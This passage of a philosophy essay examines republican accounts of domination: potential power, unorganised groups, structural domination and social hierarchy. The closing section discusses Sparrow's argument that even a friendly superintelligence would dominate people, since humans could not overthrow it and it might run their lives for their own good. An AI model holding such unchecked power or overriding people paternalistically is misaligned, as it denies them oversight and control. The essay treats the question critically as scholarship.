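A person can also gain power without gaining status. Ingham discusses Viehoff's example of a man in an egalitarian nomadic tribe who by chance becomes the only one who can negotiate with another tribe. He has great power over the agreement, but nobody knew he would have it, so nobody had reason to court him beforehand, and his status need not rise. This is because status depends partly on what people expect and what they know others expect, which is also why it can come before power.

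If courting the heir becomes an established custom, he may already be the courtiers' superior. On Ingham's account, their shared knowledge that they benefit from pleasing him is enough to make him so. Kolodny could point to the boy's present influence over them, even though nobody believes he can give out royal posts yet. If people in Joe's town began to court Ann in the same way, she too might gain rank before she gained any money, but her prospects give her no such rank if people ignore her.

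Suppose Ann has the money to buy Joe's firm, and the contract needs only one more signature. If the missing signature is hers, she could buy the firm and dismiss Joe the same day. She already has power over him, because he keeps his job only as long as she chooses not to sign or not to dismiss him. If the missing signature is the present owner's, the contract is just as close to completion, but Ann does not have this power because the owner could still refuse.

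On Pettit's account, Ann must also know what she can do. If her agent has arranged the purchase without telling her, she does not yet have a dominating power.

The present owner has promised not to dismiss Joe, but if Ann is willing to buy, the owner has the power to raise his risk of dismissal from zero to 20 per cent by selling to her. Joe's guarantee would protect him much better if it also bound future owners.

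Finally, suppose Ann has no money but has discovered an infallible way to predict share prices. She could make as much as she wanted within a year, and nobody could stop her. Shares in Joe's firm trade freely, so she could then buy a majority of them, but at present she prefers to spend her time fishing.

Ann cannot dismiss Joe this week, so she has no power over whether he works tomorrow. But she already has power over whether he will still have his job in two years, because that depends on what she decides. Unlike an heiress who must wait two years for her fortune, Ann can start today. A king with an empty treasury who could tax his subjects at will, with no chance of resistance, would already have much of the power of a rich king.

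This exception doesn't make every talented person powerful. Most people who could become rich need others to hire them, lend to them or buy from them, and those others may refuse. Also, not everyone could have Ann's advantage at once. If all investors could predict prices as well as she can, they would bid up the cheap shares before she could buy them.

Expected power generally becomes present power once it depends only on the person's own decision, and no longer on luck or on consent that others might refuse. Before then, her prospects can give her a different power if people court her, believe her threats or lend her money. For example, English heirs used to borrow on "post-obit" bonds, which they promised to repay after a relative died and left them an inheritance.

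### What precautions can attainable power justify?

Joe can ask for protection before Ann owns the firm. A law against dismissal for political speech would help both Peter and Joe. It would take away a power that Peter's employer already has. Joe already has a guarantee from his present employer, so the law would mainly protect him from Ann and any other future buyer.

In Joe's case, the precaution should be in proportion to the risk. If a hundred workers each face a 2 per cent chance of losing £20,000, their total expected loss is £40,000. Making their guarantees survive a sale would probably be worthwhile if it cost less than that. Republicans could accept a higher cost to protect workers like Peter, because the law would also free those workers from a power they are already under. Republicans could also treat the 10 per cent chance that Joe will become dominated as a reason to spend more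 than the expected loss.

The simple calculation of Joe's risk may underestimate the value of acting early. Bennett and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a company lobbies for unfair advantages, uses them to increase its market power and then uses that power to lobby for more. If Ann could do the same once she was rich, it would be much easier to limit her power before she became rich than afterward.

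Many laws already aim to stop people and companies from gaining too much power. Bennett and colleagues divide responses to the power of wealth into four groups: keeping money out of politics, correcting market failures, redistributing wealth and bringing democratic control into the economy. A government can do any of these things before a particular person becomes dangerously powerful. For example, a competition authority that blocks a merger prevents a company from gaining power.

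Such precautions can also protect people who are already powerful. In the tenth century, a Byzantine emperor forbade poor peasants to sell their land to wealthy nobles. He said he was protecting the poor, but Bennett and colleagues think he probably wanted to stop the nobles from becoming strong enough to challenge him. The law may have helped the peasants, but it also restricted what they could do with their land and helped the emperor keep his power.

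Governments should be especially careful about restricting someone merely because she might gain power over others. Ann does not dominate Joe, and she does him no wrong by hoping to become rich. Forbidding her to start a business would take away an important liberty in order to spare Joe a 2 per cent risk of dismissal. A rule about how all employers may treat their staff would protect him while restricting her much less. A stronger precaution might be reasonable if she were likely to gain a power that nobody could later take away. A 1 per cent chance that someone will become able to cancel elections may justify stronger precautions than a 10 per cent chance that someone will buy a firm.

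## Are people dominated by groups that could form but have not?

Ann has to make a fortune before she can dismiss anyone, but a group of people may already be strong enough to stop you from doing something and lack only an agreement to do so. Republicans think that groups can dominate people just as individuals can, so they have to decide whether such a group dominates you before its members agree to act.

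### The coalition problem

Keith Dowding argues that republicans will find such groups everywhere. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that for any individual at any time "there is always a coalition of others" who could stop her from doing a given thing. You can drink a coffee in a café only if the other customers don't get up together and throw you out. Dowding calls this the coalition problem, and it threatens republicans as follows:

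1. You are dominated if someone has an unchecked power to interfere with you, however unlikely they are to use it.
2. The someone can be a group.
3. For almost anything you do, some set of other people could stop you if they joined forces.
4. Often they don't join forces only because they don't want to.
5. Republicans do not accept self-restraint as a check on power.
6. So some group or other always dominates you.

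Laws help protect you from small groups, such as two muggers, because the police can stop or punish them. But no law can protect you from a group that includes the police or is large enough to overpower them.

The number of groups that could form is also enormous. Lovett and Pettit imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live near her route could overpower her together, but none could do it alone. If a hundred people live there, they make up 4,950 pairs, and in most of these pairs the two people have never spoken to each other. It would be very strange to say that every one of these pairs dominates her.

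### Does a group have to be organised?

Christian List and Pettit answered in 2011 that a group can dominate only if it is organised enough to be an agent. A group agent is organised so that its members reliably reach common judgements, keep to common purposes and coordinate their efforts. A company does this with a hierarchy of managers, who can promote employees who cooperate and dismiss those who don't.

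In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a professor is not under his students' power merely because they could stop him from teaching if they all chose to. Even if they all despise him, students in a typical class have no arrangement for acting on their feelings together. If they had agreed to drive him off the campus the next time he set an unexpected quiz, he would be under their power whether or not he ever set one.

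This answer easily handles the case of the jogger's neighbours. Pettit similarly treats powerful groups that might one day organise themselves as only potential dominators, like Ann. Lynch mobs are a harder case, because a mob has no managers and may never have held a meeting, yet it is hard to deny that such mobs had power over the people they terrorised.

### Who can check the government?

Thomas Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that republicans cannot claim that only organised groups have power, because they rely on a disorganised group to keep governments in check.

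Republicans want a strong state to protect people from one another. A strong state could dominate its citizens, so somebody has to control it. Elections are not enough, because if a government held them only when it wanted to, it would still rule at its own discretion. Pettit therefore says that citizens must be ready to resist a government that ignores them, by protest, civil disobedience and ultimately revolution. But the citizens of a country are not a group agent. They disagree about most things, and they have no way of reaching a joint view except through the state.

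Simpson calls a group like this a team. Its members can act together on a particular occasion without a standing organisation. Suppose some holidaymakers see a swimmer in trouble and could reach him by forming a human chain. Before anyone has linked arms, someone shouts, "Can we save him?" Simpson thinks it would be wrong to answer no, because the holidaymakers already have the power to rescue the swimmer, although none of them could do it alone.

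Simpson proposes the Can Do Together test to identify such powers. We imagine that some people who could coordinate all decide to do something together, while everyone else's decisions stay the same, and ask whether they would succeed. By this test, the holidaymakers can save the swimmer and the citizens can bring down their government. Two of the jogger's neighbours can also attack her, which is a problem for republicans.

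Republicans therefore face a dilemma. If people can have a joint power before they coordinate, then countless groups dominate each of us, including the citizens as a whole. If they cannot, nobody can check the state, and the state dominates us all. Simpson concludes that either way, nobody can be free in the republican sense, not even a king or a general. People would be unfree even in a society of saints, because only the saints' own good principles would stop them from ganging up on someone.

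### Three kind masters and a village well

Simpson supports the argument with the example of a slave who has three masters, at least two of whom must act together to interfere with him. In one version, one master is ready to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse to help. Each of the kind masters dominates the slave, since he would suffer interference if either changed her mind. In another version, all three are kind, so two would have to change their minds before he suffered interference. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, because it still makes sense for him to try to stay in his masters' favour.

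Simpson then describes a young Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. The young man is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not two. If an angry Brahmin, a member of the highest caste, is looking for help to attack him, the young man is clearly dominated. Now suppose that every villager has sincerely rejected the caste system, and he draws his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' moral convictions have improved, and they could still attack him together if they changed their minds. Simpson argues that these convictions can't make the Dalit free if a master's kindness doesn't make his slave free.

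The young man in the reformed village is a difficult case for republicans because he seems as free as anyone could be. Simpson does not think the young man is unfree. He thinks the case is a reason to abandon the republican account of freedom and accept that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's civic virtue, including their willingness to leave others alone.

### What must the members of a group know?

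Lovett and Pettit reply that Simpson is wrong to treat all unformed groups alike. They accept that people can have a joint power before acting together, but only if those people are already in a position to coordinate.

Suppose two of the jogger's neighbours, Ben and Carl, would each like to attack her and would welcome a partner. Lovett and Pettit say that the two men still cannot attack her together unless two further conditions are met. Each must know that they both want to, and know that the other knows it. There must also be an obvious plan that both know about, such as meeting at a particular place on her route.

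Each man needs to be aware that the other is aware of what he wants. Otherwise, Ben may know what Carl wants but think that Carl takes him for a harmless neighbour. Ben will then expect Carl to stay at home, and will stay at home himself. In principle, the same problem could arise with beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, but Lovett and Pettit do not require people to work all this out. At these higher levels, it is enough that neither man would reject the belief if he considered it.

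Ben could try to find a partner by asking around. But if he and Carl are the only two of the hundred who want to attack her, the first neighbour he asks at random has a 1 in 99 chance of being Carl. The other 98 may be horrified and call the police.

People can meet the conditions for joint power without wanting to harm anyone. Lovett and Pettit call a group a "capable team" if members who came to share a hostile wish would know that they shared it and know how to act on it. Lovett later called this a "latent team", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a group that has already solved its coordination problems or is about to.

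Their example is a Black man who enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the other customers are white. They have never discussed what to do, and they may let him drink his coffee in peace. But each of them knows and expects the following:

- If he tells the man to get out, none of the others will object.
- If the man refuses to go, the others will help to force him out.
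- The others expect the same of him and of one another.

The customers therefore dominate the man even if nobody says a word to him. They need no further plan, because everyone would know what to do on hearing "get out." By contrast, a student who charges at an unpopular professor can expect his classmates to stay in their seats unless the class has some tradition of joining in.

A latent team's power is often narrow. Being organised to boycott a producer lets people affect where he sells his goods, but it doesn't let them interfere with his other choices. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit compares such teams to lifeguards who have plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. The lifeguards would dominate people on the beach if they could decide as they pleased who could swim, but they would have no power over anyone in the town.

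The three accounts differ on whether a group dominates its possible victim. Simpson offers his test as one that republicans are committed to, not as his own view of freedom.

| | **List and Pettit: only organised groups** | **Simpson: any group that could coordinate** | **Lovett and Pettit: groups in a position to coordinate** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students who have agreed to drive out their professor after the next quiz** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
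| **Students with no agreement or tradition of this kind** | No | Yes | No |
| **Café customers who know that they would back one another** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Café customers who would back one another but don't know it** | No | Yes | No |

Lovett and Pettit's account is the most plausible for the cases in the first three rows. It explains why a mob can have power without formal organization, and why people in a lecture hall are not usually dominated by the others there.

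Their treatment of the three masters is less satisfying. They say that the masters dominate the slave only if they are already in a position to coordinate, and Simpson does not specify whether they are. Yet they admit that three people could get together so easily that the slave may have good reason to fear them even if they are not in that position. In that case, they say, he fears that his masters will gain a power over him, rather than fearing a power they already have. The eyeball test does not apply, because it tests only whether someone has enough protection against a power that another agent already has. This position is consistent, but the distinction makes little practical difference to the slave, who has to flatter the same three people every day for fear of the same punishment.

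### Could citizens resist a tyrant without threatening their neighbours?

Lovett and Pettit think that their account also solves the dilemma about the state. Citizens can check their government if each knows that many others will support anyone who protests against an abuse of power. They can know this in a country with active civic groups and proud memories of earlier protests, which also show people what to do. They may not know it where the authorities frighten people into silence or where most people don't care about politics.

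Citizens who can unite against a tyrant may be unable to unite against just anyone. Someone who called for a march against a government that had cancelled an election might get a crowd, but if he called for one against a dentist chosen at random, he would probably get no support, and people might well turn against him. Lovett and Pettit argue that the norms that help people unite against a tyrant make it harder for them to unite against an innocent person.

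The word "random" matters because people who would defend the average citizen may not defend a member of a minority they despise. A white Southern town might have risen against a governor who abolished elections, and also against a Black family who moved onto a white street. Lovett and Pettit can accept this, since their own example is a racist café. They need to show only that a people *could* have the power to resist its government without dominating anyone, which Simpson claims is impossible. They seem to succeed, but a particular democracy may still fall far short of this.

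Simpson's *Freedom and Trust* (2019) is a rejoinder to their article, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Tom Simpson* page. He had already objected to relying on social norms in his original article. Simpson accepts that people's disapproval can discourage wrongdoing without their intending it to. But disapproval prevents only some thefts and even fewer murders, so norms also need people willing to punish those who break them. Anyone the norms protect therefore depends on other people's decisions.

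This objection is weak when the potential group is small. The jogger is safe from Ben and Carl partly because the other 98 neighbours would report them, and republicans want this kind of third-party check. The objection gets stronger as the group grows. If all hundred neighbours turned against her, none would be left to report anyone. So if only their decency keeps all hundred from attacking her, she depends on their goodwill, as a slave depends on his master's.

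Republicans can still distinguish a hundred neighbours from one master. The master can change his mind and act on it immediately, while the neighbours would all have to change their minds and find out that the others had. As long as this is difficult, the jogger has some protection besides their goodwill.

But forming a group is not always difficult. Villagers who meet at the same well every morning may learn in a day what the others think, while the same number of people scattered across a city may never find out. Simpson says that readers in rich, stable countries tend to underestimate how easily crowds can form because they seldom see it happen. He calls it "a triumph of governance" when crowd violence is unlikely. Lovett and Pettit quote the remark with approval and add that governments can make people freer by raising the barriers to this kind of cooperation. Governments need to choose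 those barriers carefully, since a ban on public meetings would make lynch mobs less likely but would also make it harder for citizens to resist the government.

### Can people have a power they don't know about?

Suppose every customer in a café would gladly help to throw out a stranger, but each believes the others would be shocked. Pettit says they have the material resources to interfere with the stranger but not the power to do so. They don't realise that they could act together, and he requires that kind of awareness of anyone who dominates. He doesn't require it of the victim, so someone could be dominated by a neighbour and only find out years later.

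Kolodny disagrees. He asks whether you would suffer interference if every other will, whether it belonged to a person or a group, were set on interfering with you. He thinks that the answer is quite plausibly yes, and that republicans must therefore say that you are dominated. As Pettit reports them, Kolodny gives two answers to the suggestion that people's ignorance of their joint strength protects you:

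- Ignorance is hardly an external constraint on the people who might harm you, so it shouldn't satisfy republicans.
- Their joint strength is likely to come to light.

Pettit thinks the first answer is irrelevant. He accepts the second, but says it means only that you are likely to be dominated in future, not that you are dominated now.

Pettit seems to be right on the first answer. Ignorance, unlike a master's kindness, can make people unable to do what they want, as it does with the burglar who doesn't know the combination of the safe. Pettit already allows that an internal obstacle can take away someone's power, since he makes an exception for disabling psychological obstacles such as phobias. So an obstacle matters if it disables people, whether or not it is external.

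The second answer is harder to dismiss, because it matters how the potential members of a group would find out that they agree. Imagine two cafés, each with twenty customers who would all help to throw out a stranger but don't know this about one another. In the silent café, people lose their jobs for expressing such views, so nobody mentions them. In the talkative café, people grumble to the next table about whatever annoys them.

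On Pettit's account, neither group dominates the stranger, though the talkative customers are more likely to do so soon. But if one of the talkative customers wanted the stranger out, he would grumble, someone would agree, and the stranger could be thrown out within a minute. The stranger's position does not seem so different from that of the man in the Southern café. The talkative customers need no money, training or luck to remove him, and everyone whose help they need would give it. In the silent café, a customer who wanted the stranger out would probably keep quiet and go on believing that he was alone in wanting this.

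The same is true of individuals. A woman who has a loaded gun but thinks it is empty may still be able to shoot someone. If she had bullets in her pocket and wanted to shoot somebody, she would open the gun to load it and find it already loaded. Similarly, if Ann's agent has secretly arranged for her to buy Joe's firm, and she would naturally ring the agent if she wanted to buy it, her ignorance of the arrangement does very little to protect Joe.

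Awareness is therefore nearly the right test of whether people have a power, but a better one is whether they would discover their strength as soon as they tried to use it, and before anyone could stop them. If they would, they already have the power. They lack it if trying would be useless, as it is for the burglar, or dangerous, as it is for Ben. Republicans could accept this fairly easily, since Lovett and Pettit already say that a group may be capable if its members know of a way to get together and make a plan.

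The test still leaves some unwelcome verdicts. In Simpson's reformed village, any two people who came to hate the young Dalit might quickly discover at the well that they agreed. Unless the police or the other villagers would stop or punish such a pair, republicans would have to say that any two villagers dominate him now, although nobody in the village wishes him harm. This is the problem of the gentle giant again, with two villagers in place of the giant. Republicans can reasonably say that a country's millions of citizens do not dominate him merely because they could all turn against him, since it would be very hard for them to discover that they all had. But when the group is a few people who meet every day, republicans have to rely on courts and police, or admit that his neighbours' good character is part of what makes him free.

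## Can social position subordinate someone before anyone has power over them?

Suppose Tom has lost his job, his money will run out at the end of the month, and each of the ten employers in his town can dismiss staff at will. None of them can dismiss him today, because he doesn't work for any of them, but in a few weeks he will be working for one of them, who will then be able to dismiss him. This can happen even if the employers don't form a group or agree about anything.

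On Pettit's view, Tom is at risk of being dominated but is not yet dominated. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, reports that Pettit says the same about an unmarried woman in a sexist society who avoids relationships with men. A husband or a male employer could dominate her, but no one dominates her until she is under his direct power.

Pettit can still treat this as a serious concern, because Tom's future domination is almost certain. If the ten employers are equally likely to hire him, each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming his boss, but the chance that one of them will hire him is close to 100 per cent.

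### Having to accept some employer

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch thinks that even a very high risk is not the whole of Tom's complaint. He draws on the "labor republicans" of nineteenth-century America, who said that workers without land or tools had to take a master before they could produce anything. As Bryan (2022) explains in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, Gourevitch accepts that modern workers are much better off than slaves, since they can leave a job, complain to a tribunal and, in a democracy, vote. But in his view, people who own no productive property cannot live by stealing or count on charity, so they have no reasonable alternative to working for someone who does.

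The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the argument in general form. If someone cannot rationally refuse to enter a relationship in which another person will dominate him, he is already unfree to refuse it. Nobody has power over him yet, so the explanation must lie in the social structure that leaves him no other way to earn a living.

Suppose Tom and Mary have both decided to start work at the same firm on Monday, and nothing will change their minds. They are equally certain to have a boss by Tuesday, but Mary has enough savings to live on for twenty years and could have stayed at home. Tom already lacks that choice, and the probability that he will soon have a boss does not capture this.

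Pettit can recognise much of this. Mary's boss will have less control over her, since she can walk out whenever she likes. Pettit's case for welfare laws also covers people like Tom, for example if a new technology has made their skills redundant. Tom can therefore complain to the state if it does not help him. Pettit and Gourevitch agree that Tom has a complaint today but disagree about whether it is a complaint of domination.

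They disagree more sharply about markets. Bryan says that Pettit and Frank Lovett treat free exchange in a competitive market as a model of non-domination, because no single buyer or seller sets the price and a worker can easily leave an employer who tries to exploit him. Competition does help Tom, because a sole employer in the town could already make him do almost anything for a job, whereas none of the ten can do that alone. But if all ten forbid their staff to talk about politics, being able to choose between them will not help him speak.

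Gourevitch answers the objection that Tom could start a business by arguing that even if some workers can become owners, not all of them can. Suppose the town has a hundred workers and enough trade for five more shops. Any one of the workers might become an owner, but at least 95 of them will still need a job. Tom might be one of the five who leave this group, but that chance does not make the group any freer.

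A harder question is what makes an alternative reasonable. O'Shea, who criticizes Gourevitch but shares many of his aims, asks what we should say about people who are self-employed or can live off relatives for a while. Bryan turns to G. A. Cohen, who held that an option is not an acceptable alternative if it is particularly bad and worse than the one the person takes. Serena Olsaretti adds that an option is unacceptable if it sacrifices a basic need. By these standards, sleeping in a doorway is not a reasonable alternative to Tom's job, but a comfortable room in his sister's house might be.

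If the problem is a lack of alternatives, the state could supply some without abolishing private employers. It could pay everyone a basic income, or give every young adult enough capital to start a firm with others. Bryan doubts this would always be enough, because people may have reasonable alternatives and still need someone else's permission to do productive work. A weaver might own her loom, for example, but be able to sell cloth only through one merchant. This is a useful extension, but almost everybody in a modern economy needs other people's cooperation to produce anything. The weaver has a complaint because the merchant can set the terms without regard to her interests, and she has little to bargain with.

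### Can an institution dominate people?

Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that institutions themselves dominate people, so that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. He calls the standard republican view "dyadic" because it always involves a relation between two parties. He also considers people who have no master but could be enslaved at any time.

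Solomon Northup, a free Black violinist in New York State, was in this position until 1841, when two men lured him to Washington and a slave trader bought him. He regained his freedom twelve years later, but when the trader came before a court, the law did not allow Northup to testify against a white man. Before 1841 he had no master, and no kidnapper had picked him out. But the laws that let traders sell Black people and stopped Black people from testifying against them already exposed him to a danger that white violinists did not face.

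Republicans reply that such laws make domination possible but do not themselves dominate anyone. A law, unlike a slave trader, cannot decide to spare someone. Hasan calls this the "facilitation view". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that the view makes a slaveholder essentially the same as a bandit in an alley, because each can force someone to obey and, on this view, it doesn't matter how.

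The republican reply seems right about what a law can do, but Hasan identifies a real difference between the slaveholder and the bandit. A bandit no longer has power over his victim once the victim gets home, whereas a slave who escapes still has to fear sheriffs, courts and any passer-by who wants a reward.

### The mugger in the park

Gädeke makes this difference the basis of her account of domination. She imagines a man with a gun in a park at dusk, and asks whom he dominates. If being able to interfere is enough, he dominates everyone he could shoot, including a man lying on the grass who has not noticed him, which seems like too many people. But if he dominates only the person he points his gun at, domination seems to require interference, since pointing a gun at someone is already a threat, and a threat is a form of interference.

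Pettit's conditions for having power reduce the number of people the mugger dominates. He dominates nobody if he has left his gun at home, and he does not dominate people at the far end of the park whom he hasn't seen. But he might still dominate everyone he has seen, even if he ignores most of them.

Gädeke's solution is to ask whether the power would survive a change in circumstances. She describes a rapist in a society where men and women are equals. He may be able to attack a woman if nobody else is nearby, but anyone who turned up would stop him, and he would face punishment. She calls this an *opportunistic* capacity. In a sexist society where the police ignore rape and people blame the victim, it makes little difference whether anybody turns up or whether the woman has learned to defend herself. The rapist's capacity there is *robust*, because social norms and practices support it.

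For Gädeke, only robust capacities can amount to domination. These capacities depend on many "peripheral agents" who do not dominate the victim themselves, such as a policeman who shrugs when a woman reports a man, or a neighbour who says she led him on. The norms these agents uphold may be local to a single school. A bully can dominate children who like *Star Wars* if the staff and other pupils accept that such children are acceptable targets.

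Whether the mugger dominates anyone therefore depends on the society around him. Suppose women in two towns face the same risk of being mugged, once in every thousand evening walks. In one town, the police investigate every mugging and the courts believe the victims. In the other, officers tell women they should have stayed at home, but there happen to be fewer muggers. On Gädeke's account, muggers dominate women only in the second town, so the women there have a complaint beyond the risk of being mugged.

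Gädeke also argues that republicans will lose their dispute with Carter and Kramer if they count opportunistic power as domination. Even the best laws cannot make every mugging impossible. If every mugger dominates his victim, a state can only make domination rare, and "non-domination" seems to mean only that interference is unlikely. If domination depends instead on social norms, a state can end it by changing those norms, and a citizen who suffers an occasional crime keeps her equal status because the authorities take her side.

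The argument is less decisive than it looks. Republicans already distinguish making a mugger less likely to succeed from making him less likely to want to try. The distinction between opportunistic and robust power is also a matter of degree. Gädeke accepts that strong people dominate weak ones in a state of nature, because a lack of institutions favours the strong. She also thinks that endemic violence in a poor neighbourhood without police may involve domination. A town that kept cutting its police force could therefore turn its ordinary criminals into dominators, and it would be hard to identify when they became so.

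### The slave who robs a slaveholder

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Gädeke's view with a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South. He meets an elderly slaveholder and could beat him to death if the slaveholder refuses to hand over his money. At that moment, the escaped man has an unchecked power to interfere. But it would be very odd to describe the slaveholder simply as the dominated party, since the law still treats the escaped man as property.

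Pettit thinks that muggers do dominate their victims, so he can say that the escaped man briefly dominates the slaveholder, while many other people can dominate the escaped man by seizing him. That description is accurate, but unlike Gädeke's account, it does not identify which of the two men is the other's social inferior.

Gädeke's account does not count some held power, and even some exercised power, as domination. If the mugger in a well-policed town holds a gun to a man's head, Gädeke says that he restricts the man's choices but does not take away his status as a free person. The courts will vindicate that status afterwards, but the man may be dead by then. It seems better to say that the mugger has a terrible power over his victim without lowering the victim's rank, and to admit that people use the word "domination" to complain both of being in someone's power and of being given a lower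 rank.

### Domination when nobody in particular has power

On Gädeke's account, people can be dominated even when no individual has power over them. She describes a woman in a sexist society who works on a helpdesk for women, lives in a women's community and has no man in her life. The woman still sees advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars, and men still comment on her appearance in the street. These practices treat women's sexuality as something for men to define, and the woman has no say in them. Gädeke calls this *systemic* domination, and calls it *interpersonal* domination when a particular person also has a robust capacity to interfere.

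People are not systemically dominated just because they live under norms they cannot control. Speakers of a language all have to follow its rules, but they also all help to shape it, and the rules do not usually give some speakers power at the expense of others. Sexist norms give men power at the expense of women, which is why Gädeke says that the men in the park are not dominated even systemically.

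The table shows how Pettit's and Gädeke's verdicts differ. It leaves aside any power that people outside each case may have.

| | **Pettit: does anyone dominate this person?** | **Gädeke: interpersonal domination?** | **Gädeke: systemic domination?** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Woman in a sexist society whom the mugger has noticed** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Woman in the same park who hides behind a tree before he notices her** | No | No | Yes |
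| **Man in the same park with a gun at his head** | Yes | No | No |
| **Slaveholder whom an escaped slave is robbing** | Yes, for the moment | No | No |
| **Unmarried woman in a sexist society who avoids men** | Not yet | No | Yes |

The example of the woman behind the tree shows why Gädeke recognizes both kinds of domination. Hiding protects the woman from this mugger, but the police would still ignore her if he found her. She also has to hide, while the men do not. On Pettit's view, she is at risk of domination while she is safe from the mugger, and Pettit can object to the law that creates this risk. Gädeke thinks the norms already deny her the standing of someone whose word counts.

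Gädeke seems right that this loss of standing exists now and is not just a prediction. If an officer would laugh at the woman's complaint, she already lacks something that a man has, even if she never needs to complain. Icardi and Kolodny have debated whether we should call this domination.

### Is this domination or social hierarchy?

Icardi uses Gädeke's account to answer Kolodny's objection that republicans find domination everywhere because they treat mere possibilities as domination. On that account, neither an armed stranger nor a crowd dominates you unless a structural inequality supports their power. This is a good answer for Gädeke, but Pettit cannot use it without giving up his view that opportunistic power can dominate.

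Icardi also thinks Gädeke can explain, as Kolodny cannot, why an unemployed person like Tom seems to stand low in a social hierarchy although no particular employer is above him. Since Kolodny thinks that power over someone requires interaction, he might appeal instead to strangers' low regard for unemployed people. Icardi doubts that this is enough. She argues that discrimination is wrong not only because some people receive less esteem but also because they have less power.

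Kolodny replies that his objections may well not apply to Gädeke's theory, because it is a theory of inferiority rather than domination. Gädeke excludes the opportunistic mugger because his power does not express unequal status. Kolodny takes this to confirm that republicans confuse invasion with hierarchy.

Kolodny makes the point by adapting an example from Gädeke's later work, in which a cab driver passes a person of colour and picks up a white person further back in the queue. In Kolodny's version, there are no cabs, and drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to Black ones. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to interfere with their choices. Yet white people can get drivers to help them and Black people cannot, which is a difference in what Kolodny calls comparative power.

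Kolodny also asks who the dominator is supposed to be in systemic domination. Gädeke says peripheral agents do not themselves dominate the woman. The men who benefit from sexist norms may be unable to affect her at all, so it would be odd to say they dominate her either. Kolodny would accept that men in such a society are a dominant group, but not that they all dominate her.

Kolodny is less convincing about status. Gädeke connects domination with not being treated as "a voice worth hearing", and Kolodny objects that a learned slave might be worth hearing and still be a social inferior. But people might listen to a slave on Greek grammar and ignore him on everything else. Roman courts generally accepted even a learned slave's evidence only if he gave it under torture.

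Kolodny's main reply works well for the unmarried woman. If men can get the police to act and she cannot, they have more power over third parties than she does, whether or not any man has power over her. The reply works less well for Tom. Tom and Edith, a retired worker with a modest pension, both have much less power over other people than the ten employers do, so they may rank equally low in comparative power. But Edith can stay at home, while Tom has to put himself under one of the employers by the end of the month.

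Kolodny could rightly say that Tom has a further claim to improvement because he needs money, but this leaves out why his need is so dangerous. His poverty will force him under somebody's power and may keep him there. Pettit's case for welfare laws explains this better than an account of rank does, because it treats a lack of resources as a way people come to be dominated. Tom's condition is therefore a reason to care about more than the power someone already holds over him, but it does not show that all ten employers dominate him now.

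### What if only Ann's class can become rich?

Ann might one day buy the firm where Joe works. So far, she has differed from him only in her prospects. Suppose the town's banks lend only to members of old landowning families, and Ann belongs to one but Joe does not. His risk of losing his job because of her is still 2 per cent, and she still cannot dismiss him today.

But the bankers already treat Ann and Joe differently. They would study Ann's business plan over lunch and turn Joe away at the door. On Kolodny's account, Ann's greater ability to get other people to help her could make her Joe's superior before she has borrowed any money, at least if she uses or welcomes the advantage. Gädeke could call Joe's position systemic domination if the banks' rule belonged to a wider set of norms that gave working families less say, but not if it were only one banker's snobbery.

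The rule could also give Ann power over Joe sooner. If the bankers never refuse anyone from Ann's class, and the firm's owner would sell to anyone in it, Ann only has to ask. She is then in almost the same position as someone who has the money and only has to write a cheque.

Even if nobody in Ann's class is sure of getting a loan, Joe may be nearly certain to work for one of them eventually. Suppose thirty families, not including Joe's, can borrow enough to buy a firm. Each may have only a small chance of buying the one where Joe works, but any buyer who needs a loan will come from those families. If the banks began lending to everyone on equal terms, Joe would no longer have this complaint about his class, though he would still face the same risk from Ann.

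## Does a powerful AI dominate people before it uses its capabilities?

People have reason to worry about employers, crowds and companies, all of which consist of other people, but some philosophers think that a machine could dominate them too. Republican philosophers say that a slave lives as his master pleases, however kind the master is. The same is true of a pet and its owner, and some technologists have compared our future with intelligent machines to the life of a pet. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that he liked the idea of being the family pet and having someone take care of him.

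### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far cleverer than any human being, would dominate people even if it was friendly to them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If that is right, we should not want to live under a dominating power.
3. If we should not want to live under a dominating power, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
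4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most people accept the first premise. The second follows if freedom is the absence of domination. The third depends on the further claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices at will. Few people would deny that a superintelligence could interfere, so the dispute is about whether its friendliness would stop it from doing so at will.

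Sparrow thinks benevolence would not stop a superintelligence from dominating people, because a dictator who interferes only for people's own good is still a dictator. Consulting people before it acted would not be enough either. Governments also consult people, but the ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He adds that people could not look it in the eye as equals.

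Engineers might try to build an AI that could never act against human interests. Sparrow accepts that such an AI would preserve human freedom, but doubts that anyone could build one. He also asks whether a machine that cannot form certain desires would be an agent. Luck replies that most of us could not form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents.

This reply matters because, for Pettit, an agent with goodwill can still have the power to interfere, but one that is strictly unable to interfere does not. If an AI is friendly only in the way a kind master is, it still has the power to harm people. It arguably lacks that power if it is as incapable of forming a hostile intention as Lehrer's man is of choosing a red sugar ball. But it might still be able to run people's lives for what it took to be their own good. Republicans would object to that too, so engineers would have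 to rule out unwanted help as well as malice.

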